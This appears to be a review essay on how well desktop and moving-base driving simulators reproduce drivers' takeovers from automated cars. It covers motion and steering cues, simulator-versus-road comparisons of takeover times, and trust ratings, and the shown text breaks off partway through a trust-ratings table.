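In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) propose a standard simulator test that divides a takeover into perception, awareness, decision and action. For example, a driver reading a phone has to notice the alarm, look up, work out what is happening, put hands and feet in place, steer or brake, and then settle back into steady driving. Some of these steps overlap, since drivers can move their hands while their eyes are still searching.

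A desktop simulator can reproduce the alarm's sound and light. Some designs also make the car brake as it gives the alarm, which is meant to give drivers more time. The braking also jolts drivers, and a participant at a desk would not feel this. *Influence of automated brake application on take-over situations* describes a test of such braking with 48 people in BMW's moving-base simulator. Schömig and colleagues consider motion particularly important for testing alarms of this kind.

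Drivers work out the situation mostly by eye. In the proposed test, an obstacle appears 221 metres ahead when the alarm goes off, sometimes with a faster car approaching from behind. The driver has about eight seconds to choose a lane and decide whether to brake first. In one of the experiments behind the test, 20 people drove a moving-base simulator with and without a warning light in the door mirror. The light made takeovers faster only when there was traffic behind. Information about other cars seems to matter most while drivers are working out the situation, and a motion platform does not provide it.

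Steering force matters once the driver's hands reach the wheel, and motion matters once the driver steers or brakes. Drivers then adjust their steering and braking to how the car responds, so the last two steps of a takeover should be affected most in a simulator without motion or steering force.

### What a person looking at a phone can feel

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h through a bend with a radius of 500 metres. Its sideways acceleration is v²/r, or about 1.5 m/s², which is half the deceleration of a fairly firm stop. Someone reading a phone in that car can feel which way the road is bending without looking up. They can also feel the bend end and the car slow down for traffic. These sensations may make them look up before any alarm sounds.

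A participant reading a phone at a desktop simulator gets none of this, except what they can infer from the engine sound. They may not know about the bend until they look at the screen, so they should need longer to understand the situation than a driver in a real car would. Someone watching the road sees the bend in both the simulator and the car, so they lose much less information. This is an inference, but it fits Klüver and colleagues' finding that motion helped manual drivers mainly while they were looking away from the road.

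### Urgent alarms on straight and curved roads

The best-known experiment on motion and takeovers supports the idea that the road matters. In *Feel the Movement*, Borojeni, Boll and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers often evaluate takeover requests in simulators that don't move, although motion is an important source of information for people looking at another task. In a moving-base simulator, they gave people urgent and non-urgent requests on straight and curved roads.

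In a simulator with motion, people responded quickly to urgent takeover requests on straight roads, as earlier work had found. On curved roads, they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. Borojeni and colleagues conclude that an automated car should adapt its takeover requests to the road it is on.

A study without motion would probably have concluded that an urgent alarm is better everywhere. That was the accepted view, and Liang and colleagues still report in their 2025 review that people generally respond faster in highly urgent situations, though they mean the situation, not the sound of the alarm. A carmaker that acted on this conclusion would fit an alarm that slows drivers' reactions in curves, where they have to steer correctly straight away. The simulator would have lacked even relative validity for alarms in curves.

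It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from motion, because a curve also makes the takeover more difficult on a motionless screen, where the driver still has to match the bend at once. Separating the two explanations requires running the same curves and alarms with the motion platform switched off. It is also unclear why the responses were slower. Drivers who feel a sideways pull may realise that a careless grab at the wheel would throw the car off course, and so check the road before acting. In that case they would look up as early as usual but steer later, which might be safer than responding quickly.

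Many takeover experiments could not have found this reversal, because they avoid curves. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which used a fixed-base simulator, gave takeover requests only on straight roads to reduce simulator sickness. The test by Schömig and colleagues also gives the alarm on a straight road, though they recommend a moving-base simulator.

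An earlier paper, *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014), reports a test of 16 people in a moving-base simulator on a straight road, in a work zone and in a sharp curve. Adding a sound to the takeover request helped most in the difficult situations. This need not conflict with the later finding, because adding a sound alerts people who are looking away, whereas making the sound more urgent only changes how pressing the request seems. A driver in a curve could benefit from an added sound but be put off by a more urgent one.

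### Few experiments switch the motion off

Experiments that compare takeovers with and without motion seem to be very rare, even among work from 2025 and 2026. Schömig and colleagues recommend a motion platform for takeover tests and cite only Borojeni and colleagues in support. Schömig's group ran all five of its own experiments in a moving-base simulator. Those experiments compared alarm sounds, warning lights, time budgets and ways of keeping drivers attentive, so they do not show whether turning the platform off would have changed any result.

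Researchers have made this comparison for manual driving. El Hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Physical Motion Cues on Driver Braking Performance*, had people brake at a target point with no motion, mild motion and full motion. These drivers were already in control and knew they had to stop, so they skipped the first four steps of a takeover.

Test-track studies include real motion but cannot isolate its effect. In *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) gave 22 people four critical takeovers in a real car, partly to uncover effects of motion and real risk. Participants reacted faster than people in simulator studies, but the car differed from a simulator in motion, danger, steering and view, so any of these could explain the faster reactions.

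Recent simulator papers tend to mention the problem without measuring it. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of how people decide whether to follow an automated car's suggestions, suggests that missing motion may distort the sense of speed and make a situation feel less urgent. It also suggests that people may perform better in a simulator because they have fewer sensations to process. These are guesses about the study's own limitations. Less urgency might slow people's reactions, but having less to process might speed them up.

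### What the hands find when they reach the wheel

In current cars, the steering wheel turns with the front wheels even when the automation is steering, so a driver who takes over in a bend grasps a wheel that is already turned. Once the automation stops steering, the driver has to hold the wheel there against the pull of the tyres. If the driver's grip is too loose, the wheel turns back towards the centre and the car drifts towards the outside of the bend.

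A gaming wheel without a motor stays centred while the simulated car goes round the bend, so the software has to deal with the mismatch when the driver takes over. If it straightened the simulated front wheels to match the gaming wheel, the car in the 500-metre bend would be ½ × 1.5 × t² metres off its path after t seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has just under a metre to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after about 1.1 seconds. The driver would have to correct an error that would not have occurred in a real car, and the researcher might record the correction as poor steering.

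Some simulators avoid this problem by turning the wheel. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), participants rested their hands loosely on a wheel that moved with the picture, and took over by pressing a paddle behind it. Dols, Boix and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System*, built a fixed-base simulator around the body of a Fiat Croma, with a motor that turns the wheel during automated driving and resists the driver's hands. They note that little has been published on how the controls of such simulators are designed. In a pilot test with five volunteers, average speeds in the simulator were within 1 km/h of those on the real road. That comparison was for automated driving, so it doesn't show whether people steer realistically after a takeover.

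### A steering wheel that stays still

Kerschbaum, Lorenz and Bengler (2014), in *Highly automated driving with a decoupled steering wheel*, tested what happens if the wheel does not turn while the car drives itself. They wanted to know whether keeping the wheel still could make reading or working more comfortable in future cars, but the question also matters for anyone using a gaming wheel. They tested 48 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator with a complete car. The car drove itself along a motorway at a default speed of 120 km/h while participants searched for shapes on a tablet in front of the steering wheel. The takeover request came at the top of the first curve of an S-bend around a construction site.

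One group had an ordinary wheel that turned with the bend. For the second group, the wheel stayed straight during automated driving and then turned to the correct angle within 0.2 seconds of the request. The third group's wheel moved the same way as the second's but had no visible spokes, so drivers could not see its angle.

| Average after the takeover request | Turning wheel | Still wheel | Still wheel, no visible spokes |
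|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the tablet | 0.34 s | 0.34 s | 0.36 s |
| Hands in final position | 2.27 s | 1.96 s | 1.47 s |
| Largest steering angle | 13.3° | 12.5° | 10.5° |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 21 cm | 17 cm | 15 cm |
| Peak acceleration | 1.10 m/s² | 1.22 m/s² | 1.03 m/s² |

The wheel without visible spokes led to significantly better hand position, steering angle and lane position than the ordinary one. It was also easier to grip, because there were no spokes for the thumbs to avoid, so the improvement may not have come from the wheel staying still.

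There were no significant differences between the turning wheel and the still wheel, but technical failures left only 11 and 12 people in these groups, and even fewer for the eye measurements. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in time to place the hands on the wheel runs from 0.85 seconds faster with the still wheel to 0.23 seconds slower, so a long delay is unlikely. A sizable effect on peak acceleration remains possible, because that interval extends to an increase of about 0.3 m/s², or nearly 30%.

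In a separate drive without the tablet, 32 participants experienced both a steering wheel that turned and one that stayed still. Only 22% noticed the difference without help, and 47% did not recall it even when the researchers explained it. The bends were gentle, with steering angles of no more than about 6°, and a still wheel would be more obvious on a winding road.

These results suggest that a motorised gaming wheel does not need to turn during automated driving on a motorway, as long as the software turns it to the right angle at the handover. They do not show that steering force is unnecessary, because all three groups had a wheel that pushed back normally once they were driving.

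### Wrong steering force and wrong steering ratio

The best evidence on steering after a change in the wheel's behaviour comes from a real-car study, *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016). Drivers needed a significant period to return to their previous way of steering when the ratio between the steering wheel and the front wheels had changed since they were last in control, but not when the steering torque had changed.

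*Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015), a doctoral thesis on this work, describes how people made repeated lane changes in an experimental car with electronically controlled steering. Russell could change the steering ratio, reverse the steering direction, make the wheel heavier or imitate an icy road. Russell concluded that drivers adapt their steering to the wheel's angle, not its torque. Lene Harbott, one of the researchers, explained in Popular Science's *New study* that drivers with more sensitive steering tended to overshoot the first large movement and then had to correct it.

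This makes the steering ratio a more likely source of overcorrection in desktop simulators than wheel stiffness. Participants have habits from their own cars, and a gaming wheel that turns the simulated car twice as sharply for the same movement would disrupt those habits. Researchers can correct the ratio in software at no cost. But Russell made the steering heavier rather than removing its force, so the experiment doesn't show how people would manage with a completely limp wheel.

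*Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* describes a test-track experiment that came closer to removing the steering force. In it, 45 people drove a car that, for some of them, could steer itself around an obstacle. Some drivers stayed connected to the steering and felt its force, while others were temporarily disconnected. The disconnected group avoided the obstacle better but had more trouble countering the car when it swerved for no reason. Disconnecting them removed most of their influence on the front wheels as well as the force in their hands, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

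Other researchers add forces to help the driver. *Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes an experiment on steering guidance after a takeover request, in which a car travelling at 80 km/h was 100 metres, or 4.5 seconds, from fallen boxes. Switching off such guidance leaves the ordinary steering force in place. No experiment seems to have removed only that ordinary force during a takeover.

Steering force can also change the recorded takeover time without changing what the driver does. The automation in the BMW simulator switched off when the driver applied more than 1 newton metre of torque to the wheel, while Schömig and colleagues count a steering reaction once the steering angle reaches 2°. If a passive wheel had the spring that Toffin and colleagues used, which resists with 1.5 newton metres per radian, a driver would have to turn it 38° to reach 1 newton metre, but only 0.05 newton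 metres would turn it 2°. A weight of about 30 grams hanging from the rim could do that, so a hand landing on the wheel might count as steering.

### Which measures are likely to suffer most

The table sorts the usual measures by how much they probably depend on motion and steering force, and shows whether each entry is based on data or reasoning. None of the data come from a desktop simulator.

| Measure | Without motion | Without realistic steering |
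|---|---|---|
| First reaction on a straight road at constant speed | Little change (reasoning) | Little change, unless a small steering angle stops the clock (reasoning) |
| First reaction in a curve | May rank alarms wrongly (data on curves from a moving-base simulator, reasoning about the role of motion) | No clear change if the wheel stays still and then turns to match (data, moving-base simulator) |
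| Choice between braking and changing lanes | Some change possible (reasoning) | Little change (reasoning) |
| Steering after the takeover | Worse (data from manual driving, reasoning for takeovers) | Worse with the wrong ratio, no lasting effect from heavier steering (data, real car), unknown with no force |
| Braking after the takeover | Harsher (data from manual driving, reasoning for takeovers) | No direct effect (reasoning) |

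The desktop simulator's effect on the choice of manoeuvre is the least certain. Drivers choose mainly from what they see ahead and in the mirrors, so missing motion and steering force may matter little. But participants at a desk don't feel hard braking, so some may brake where they would otherwise have changed lanes. Drivers in the gym-ball experiment also braked more often in a moving-base simulator than on the track.

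A laboratory with a desktop simulator might respond by measuring only the first reaction on straight roads. That could miss differences in how well people control the car after they react. In a test-track study by Wintersberger and colleagues, reaction times barely changed with what participants had been doing before the alarm, but those who had been reading on a handheld device controlled the car significantly worse afterwards.

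## Do takeover times measured in simulators match those measured on the road?

In the best-known direct comparison, drivers on a motorway took back control about 1.5 seconds sooner than drivers in a fixed-base simulator with a full cab, so the simulator lacked absolute validity for takeover time. But the two groups used different controls and had different training, so the simulator may explain only part of the gap. The drivers faced no emergency in either setting, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a desktop simulator.

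### The same request in a Jaguar and a Tesla

*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's 2017 doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 other people on public motorways. Eriksson also published the results as an article with Banks and Stanton. The simulator was a complete Jaguar XJ with a 140° projected view and no motion. The real car was a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which the drivers had to supervise throughout.

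Drivers in both settings travelled at about 70 mph (113 km/h). Every 30 to 45 seconds, a computer voice and an icon prompted them to take control or hand it back to the car. Each drive included about 24 prompts, half of each kind. There was no hazard ahead, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe to respond.

| Measure | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
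| Taking control, spread of the middle half | 1.63 s | 1.16 s |
| Taking control, fastest and slowest | 1.97 and 25.75 s | 1.21 and 15.41 s |
| Handing control to the car, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Handing control to the car, spread of the middle half | 1.96 s | 2.83 s |
| Handing control to the car, fastest and slowest | 2.82 and 23.88 s | 1.33 and 25.16 s |

At 70 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in 1.5 seconds, the difference between the simulator and road takeover times. Eriksson accepts that the simulator lacked absolute validity and suggests that drivers respond faster on the road partly because they perceive more risk.

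The controls are another likely cause. Simulator drivers had to press one of two buttons on a touchscreen in the centre console, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. Eriksson argues that this mattered little, because earlier comparisons of simulators and roads found similar differences when people used in-car devices. But drivers have to look at a touchscreen and reach for it to press a button, while a driver whose hand is already on the steering wheel can take over without doing either. The researchers did not encourage Tesla drivers to let go of the wheel. These drivers had also completed extra training for insurance and had used driver assistance systems before.

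The statistical test also overstates how certain the difference is. According to the thesis, it compared each person's median time and gave a Z value of −10.4 for taking control. With groups of 26 and 12, however, Z cannot exceed about 4.9 in magnitude, even if every road driver is faster than every simulator driver. The calculation must have treated each response as independent, although each person contributed about a dozen. The published p-value is therefore unreliable, although the difference is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a correct test.

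### Why two sorted lists correlate so strongly

Eriksson still sees strong evidence of relative validity, because the simulator and road times had a correlation of 0.97 for taking control and 0.96 for handing it over. But the method almost guarantees correlations this high, because Eriksson pooled the times into one simulator list and one road list, then sorted each from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Before pooling the times, Eriksson had paired each Tesla driver with a simulator driver of the same gender and similar age and experience. If one of the pair had more recorded times, Eriksson deleted some at random to make the numbers equal.

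Sorting the times removes any link between a time and the person who produced it. In this invented example, five people each take over in both a simulator and a car.

| Driver | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 8.5 s |
| B | 4 s | 4 s |
| C | 5 s | 3 s |
| D | 6 s | 2.5 s |
| E | 12 s | 2 s |

The people who are slowest to take over in the simulator are fastest on the road, and the correlation is −0.66. Sorting the road times from shortest to longest pairs a road time of 2 seconds with a simulator time of 3, 2.5 with 4, and so on up to 8.5 with 12. The correlation rises to 0.998, although nobody has behaved differently and the averages remain 6 seconds in the simulator and 4 on the road.

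Two sorted lists always rise together, so their correlation cannot be negative. Takeover times are also skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. The slow ones dominate the correlation because they lie far from the average. In the example, the slowest pair accounts for almost three-quarters of the sum in the numerator of the correlation formula.

A correlation also ignores the difference between the averages, because it measures only how close the points lie to a straight line. Suppose that each sorted road time y is related to the simulator time x next to it by

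y = a + bx

where b is positive. The correlation is then exactly 1, whatever the values of a and b. The road times could be half as long as the simulator times, or ten seconds longer, without lowering it.

A correlation of 0.97 does not show that the two sets of times have the same shape. If times in one setting followed a bell curve and times in the other were spread evenly between two limits, the sorted lists would still have a correlation of √(3/π), or about 0.98, in large samples.

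Comparing sorted values is a reasonable way to look for similarities in shape, and both settings produced a long tail of slow responses. However, this comparison does not establish relative validity, which concerns differences between conditions. The simulator drivers took a median of 6.06 seconds to take control when they had been reading a magazine, about 1.5 seconds longer than when they had been watching the road. Nobody read a magazine in the Tesla, so the study cannot show whether reading slows drivers as much on a real road.

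Only the difference in time between taking control and handing it over can be compared across the two settings. Taking control was 0.36 seconds slower than handing it over in the simulator, but 0.10 seconds faster on the road. Because these differences are small and the controls were not the same, the results don't refute relative validity, but they don't support it either.

### A trial on a university campus

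VENTURER, a project in Bristol funded by the British government, also compared takeovers in a simulator and an automated vehicle. The simulator was static, according to *Researchers study human reaction to sharing control with driverless car* (2016). The vehicle was BAE Systems' Wildcat, which drove circuits of a university campus. Robohub's *VENTURER driverless car project publishes results of first trials* (2017) reports that 50 people used the simulator, the vehicle or both, but *A Connected Autonomous Vehicle Testbed* (Kent, Pipe and colleagues, 2020) states that every participant used both.

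The project measured takeover time and total handover time. AXA's *VENTURER Insurance and Legal Report 2017/18* (2018) defines takeover time as the time from the request until the driver's hands are back on the controls. Total handover time is longer because it runs until the person drives as they normally would.

*Manual takeover and handover of a simulated fully autonomous vehicle* (Morgan, Alford and colleagues, 2017) reports the simulator results for 31 drivers. Takeover time was about 2 seconds at 30, 40 and 50 mph and significantly longer at 20 mph. Some measures of driving took 15 to 20 seconds to return to normal at 20 and 30 mph. At 50 mph, most measures had not settled when recording stopped after 55 seconds.

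The Wildcat drove only at 20 mph, so the two settings can be compared only at the lowest of the four speeds. Robohub gives a single range of 2 to 3 seconds for takeovers in urban driving, with no separate figure for the vehicle. It also reports that the trial found "no major differences" between the simulator and the Wildcat, and that this validates the future use of simulators. Without separate averages or a margin chosen in advance, readers cannot tell how large a difference would have counted as major. Similar behaviour at 20 mph on a campus would also be weak evidence of similar behaviour on a motorway.

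Burges Salmon (2018), a law firm that took part in the project, reports that drivers in the trial needed almost three seconds to regain full control at 20 mph. That figure fits the time drivers took to touch the controls much better than the time they took to return to normal driving, which Robohub puts at 10 to 20 seconds. An insurer or carmaker who confused the two times would expect drivers to be ready far too soon.

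### Takeovers on test tracks and public roads

Earlier simulator studies had found that people drove worse when they took over after a period of automation, with delayed responses and harsher manoeuvres. In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars tested 17 Volvo employees on a test track to find out whether the same happens in a real car.

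The car was a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was steering it with a second wheel. Participants followed another car at up to 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, a tone, a message and a tug of the seat belt signaled them to take over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. Five to seven seconds after the request, the car in front moved aside to reveal a simulated road-work zone, which participants had to steer through without hitting the cones.

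All the drivers switched off the automation well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They started to steer at about the same time as in manual driving or earlier, whether they had spent 4.5 or 14 minutes in automated mode. Speeds and accelerations were slightly higher than in manual driving. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that the after-effects of automation were smaller than those in simulator studies.

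The result may mostly reflect differences between the scenarios rather than the difference between a simulator and a car. The simulator studies typically used speeds above 100 km/h and had a broken-down vehicle appear soon after the takeover request. On the test track, participants drove more slowly and had several seconds to settle before they saw the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the realistic setting from that of the extra time. Everyone also drove through the cones twice manually before doing so after automation, which may have hidden some after-effects.

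They also describe an earlier study on public roads, in which all drivers resumed control safely and stabilised their driving within 5 seconds. No hazard followed those takeovers either. Wintersberger and colleagues tested critical takeovers on a track, but the faster reactions they found could have several causes.

Takeover times on public roads can be much shorter than those in the Tesla experiment. Eriksson cites a 2015 report by Google in which professional test drivers responded to 272 automation failures in an average of 0.84 seconds. These drivers were trained, and their job was to watch for trouble. There is therefore no single road takeover time that a simulator should match, and a simulator study of people reading magazines needs to be compared with a study of people doing the same in a real car.

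### What reviews can tell about the type of simulator

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies is the usual benchmark. The average takeover time in a study or condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues' summary of the influences it identified lists the time available, practice, the presence of a takeover request and other tasks, especially ones that involve holding a device, among others, but not the type of simulator.

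The type of simulator may still matter. The meta-analysis included hardly any real-car studies and grouped them with moving-base simulators. Laboratories with expensive simulators may also choose different alarms, tasks and warning times from those with cheap ones, so comparing their averages mixes the effects of these choices with the effect of the equipment. To isolate the equipment's effect, researchers would have to run the same experiment on several simulators, as Klüver and colleagues did for manual driving.

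In another 2019 review, *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues similarly found that takeover time depends significantly on the time available, repeated exposure to takeovers, handheld tasks and whether the automation fails without warning. They also found that drivers respond to an emergency much as they do in manual driving, but later.

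Later work has added warnings about simulators but little evidence of how large the error is. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 18 variables to predict average takeover times. The researchers caution that most of the source studies used simulators, where people perceive less risk. They also note that whether a collision happens depends on the individual driver's takeover time, which an average cannot show.

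In 2025, Liang and colleagues still gave the range and mean of takeover times from 2019. They add that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which studies takeovers in everyday driving, describes much of the research as relying on simulators.

The 2019 meta-analysis can also give simulator researchers false reassurance, because nearly all the studies behind its mean of 2.72 seconds used simulators. *Your Interface, Your Control* reports an average reaction time of 2.69 seconds in a three-screen experiment on warning displays and notes that this is consistent with the meta-analysis, but the match shows only that its result resembles those of other simulator studies.

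The average of 2.69 seconds also leaves out the 18 of 232 takeover requests that participants missed in that experiment. If each missed request counts as 7 seconds, the longest time allowed, the average rises to about 3.0 seconds. Laboratories that treat missed requests differently will report different averages even if their participants behave identically.

### Expectation, repetition and short sessions

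Some problems with takeover times come from the experiment's design and would remain in a real car. Participants usually know that an alarm is coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* acknowledges that this probably influenced its results, and that reaction times may be shorter than in real driving, where people spend longer in automated mode and rarely have to intervene. One of its two experiments used longer automated periods, but some participants could still roughly predict the takeover.

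Repeated alarms also shorten reaction times, yet most experiments collect many responses from each person because this saves time and money. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a study for the British government, tested 97 people in eight trials each, using simulators that the researchers describe as high-fidelity. In one of the two scenarios, the takeover request came after 2 to 4 minutes, whereas the owner of an automated car might drive for weeks between requests.

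Participants also have little time to become tired or bored. De Winter and colleagues found driving times for 91 of the experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis. The median was 36 minutes per person, including practice, and the mean was 51. They argue that average takeover times of 1 to 4 seconds may therefore be too optimistic. They quote Farber, who wrote in 1999 that there was no rational basis for assuming any relationship between alertness in a simulator and alertness in a real automated car.

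These biases also affect road experiments. Drivers in the Tesla received requests just as often as those in the Jaguar simulator, and the test-track drivers at Volvo spent only half an hour in the car. A simulator could match either experiment and still give the wrong takeover times for ordinary driving.

Another problem with road experiments is that someone else is usually there to prevent an accident. A qualified safety driver sat beside each participant in the Tesla, ready to tell them to take over or to press an emergency stop button. Participants may relax because a professional is watching, or respond faster because they don't want to look careless. Simulator studies rarely need a safety driver, so this is another difference between the settings that is unrelated to fidelity.

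Expectation, repetition and short sessions probably make recorded takeover times too short, while a lack of danger or an awkward touchscreen can make them too long. Subtracting the 1.5 seconds reported in the Southampton study therefore can't correct a simulator result, especially one from a desktop simulator where the driver takes over by pressing a button under the thumb.

### What happens when researchers match the procedure

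A study of collision warnings in manual driving shows how much the procedure can matter. Two experiments in the same American research programme had produced conflicting results. In a simulator, a sound combined with a visual display or a brief pulse of the brakes helped drivers react sooner. On a test track, only a tug of the seat belt helped.

In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test-track procedure in the NADS-1, a moving-base simulator. Drivers followed another car at 35 mph and looked away to read a series of numbers. While they read, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stopped vehicle. When the warning came, drivers were on average 2.06 seconds from a collision on the track and 2.12 seconds in the simulator.

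With this procedure, the simulator results were similar to those from the track. But the researchers had to drop 20 of the 56 people they enrolled, mostly because they were too far from the car in front or did not look away at the right moment. They also caution that their results may not apply to small simulators.

The method of recording eye movements also affected the comparison. On the track, drivers looked back at the road when they were an average of 1.03 seconds from a collision. In the simulator, the average was 1.16 seconds when researchers judged it from video and 0.44 seconds when they used an eye tracker. The two simulator figures differ by 0.72 seconds, whereas the video-based figure differs from the track figure by 0.13 seconds.

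### Why calm takeovers cannot validate emergencies

McDonald and colleagues distinguish between non-emergency takeovers, in which drivers resume control at their own pace, and emergency takeovers, which follow an event such as an unexpected obstacle. Eriksson's comparison and the VENTURER trial included only non-emergency takeovers. The Chalmers researchers also designed their road-work zone so that it would not require emergency swerving or braking.

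In a non-emergency, takeover time depends mostly on when the driver chooses to act, since they may first finish a sentence, check the mirrors or let a lorry pass. In an emergency, it depends mostly on how fast the driver can look up, understand the danger and respond. A simulator might reproduce one of these times and distort the other. For example, people in a simulator may be slow to respond to a calm spoken request to take over because they have no reason to hurry, but react to a stopped car as fast as they would on the road. Or they may respond to the request as promptly as on the road, but react less urgently to the stopped car because they know it isn't real.

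Urgency has a large effect on takeover times. Eriksson describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers took an average of 4.3 seconds to take over when the warning came 2 seconds before the critical event. With a 30-second warning, they took 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. The faster response came after the emergency, so that experience may have made drivers quicker. Changing the warning time changed the average by at least 2.5 seconds, more than the difference between the Jaguar simulator and the Tesla.

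Two errors can also cancel out and make a simulator look accurate. The Tesla drivers' median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, close to the average of 2.96 seconds in 25 earlier papers reviewed by Eriksson. This doesn't show that simulators match the road, because most of the earlier experiments involved an approaching hazard, while the Tesla drivers could take as long as they liked. When simulator drivers could also take as long as they liked, their median was 4.56 seconds.

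To validate simulator results for emergency takeovers, researchers would need to give people the same urgent request in a simulator and a real car. They can do some of this on a test track with soft obstacles, but *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, which used a moving-base simulator, notes that some critical situations could never be staged safely in the real world. For those, researchers can test parts of the response on a track, such as how fast people look up or brake, but have to rely on a simulator for the rest.

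### Are there too many takeover experiments?

De Winter and colleagues doubt that the hundreds of takeover experiments have taught researchers much. They compare the field to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve small puzzles without questioning their shared assumptions. They argue that research on braking had already produced many of the findings. By the 1930s, reviews had shown that drivers react more slowly when a task is complex or distracting. Green's well-known review of braking times (2000) covers expectation, age, urgency and mental load, all of which takeover researchers have studied again. Yet only five of the 119 works in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues cite it.

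De Winter and colleagues also question the standard scenario, in which the car warns the driver 7 seconds before reaching an obstacle. At 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle from 233 metres away, and they ask why a car with such good sensors wouldn't brake or steer around it itself. For roadworks and motorway exits, the car could use a map to warn the driver at least 20 seconds ahead. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, the automation failed to detect the hazard and gave no warning, so de Winter and colleagues recommend more research on takeovers without a request.

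There is a reasonable case for the experiments. De Winter and colleagues accept that people will continue to take over from automated cars, and that the research has produced substantial knowledge within its own framework. Their commentary also lists objections from reviewers and colleagues, who point out that the experiments have compared many warning displays and traffic situations, and measured eye movements and acceptance as well as speed. De Winter and colleagues reply that most of these variations use the same unrealistic surprise, and that the influential 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues already measured where people looked and how well they drove.

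Their criticism is strongest against studies that only produce another estimate of takeover time, and weaker against studies that compare two designs for a car. Researchers can predict from old braking studies that a distracted driver will be slow, but not which of two new displays drivers will notice first. Repeating similar experiments also has some value, since the effect of a second takeover became clear only when Zhang and colleagues combined many studies. But if nearly all the experiments use short sessions, an expected alarm and simulated danger, adding more of them makes the average more precise without bringing it any closer to drivers' takeover time on the road.

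## Do ratings of trust and comfort given in a simulator match those given in a real car?

Average trust ratings from a simulator and a real automated vehicle can be within 0.1 points of each other on a 0-to-10 scale. But the same situation does not always affect both ratings in the same way. In one experiment, people trusted a real vehicle more when it gave way to a cyclist, but giving way made no difference to trust in a simulator. Comfort ratings depend on how the simulator moves. People who give an automated car the same ratings may still rely on it to different degrees.

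### The same software in a cab and on a campus

The VENTURER project followed its takeover trial with two trials of trust that required no takeovers. In *Trust in an Autonomously driven Simulator and Vehicle Performing Maneuvers*, Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2018) took people through T-junctions in both a simulator and a real vehicle. The simulator was a fixed-base Land Rover cab with a 180° projected view. The real vehicle was again the Wildcat, which drove around the campus at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The same decision software controlled both and always gave way to other vehicles.

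After each turn, participants rated their trust from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). Half started with the simulator. The team recruited 46 people, but several left the simulator early, some because of nausea, so the comparison included only 37.

Average trust was 7.86 in the simulator and 7.76 in the Wildcat. Morgan and colleagues had predicted higher trust in the simulator for every turn, because the simulator does not move. They found this only for left turns out of the side road, which are the easiest turns in Britain because the car does not cross a lane of traffic. The published statistics imply that trust in these turns was about 0.8 points higher in the simulator (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.1). For right turns, the difference was not significant and was probably no more than about half a point in either direction.

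The overall averages therefore match more closely than some of the ratings for individual manoeuvres. If ratings in the simulator were 0.8 points higher for two of the seven manoeuvres but only 0.1 higher overall, they were probably slightly lower for the other five. The researchers mention that the simulator moved jerkily at some junctions, which may have lowered trust.

Trust in right turns into the side road was higher in both settings when the vehicle had to wait for an oncoming car, although Morgan and colleagues had also expected people to trust the vehicle less when other traffic was near. They suggest that the turn felt more controlled because the vehicle always gave way.

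For right turns out of the side road, traffic raised trust significantly in the Wildcat (p = 0.01) but not in the simulator (p = 0.12). Two nearly identical effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so a direct test of whether the effect of traffic depended on the setting is more relevant, and it showed no significant difference (p = 0.84). This doesn't establish relative validity, because traffic changed trust by only about 0.15 to 0.3 points and the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a difference that large between the settings.

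### A cyclist who raised trust only on the road

Parkin, Crawford and colleagues (2022) used the Wildcat and the Land Rover simulator again in *Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles*, with participants who mainly drove, cycled or walked. The vehicle crossed a zebra crossing, overtook a parked car and turned right into a side road, sometimes giving way to a pedestrian or cyclist. Members of the research team played the pedestrians and cyclists on the campus, and computer-drawn figures replaced them in the simulator. The researchers recruited 134 people, and the table shows the average trust ratings of the 76 who completed at least two circuits in each setting.

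| Manoeuvre | Real vehicle | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, nobody there | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Zebra crossing, giving way to a pedestrian | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Overtaking a parked car, road clear | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Overtaking a parked car, giving way to a cyclist | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Right turn, road clear | 8.1 | 7.9 |
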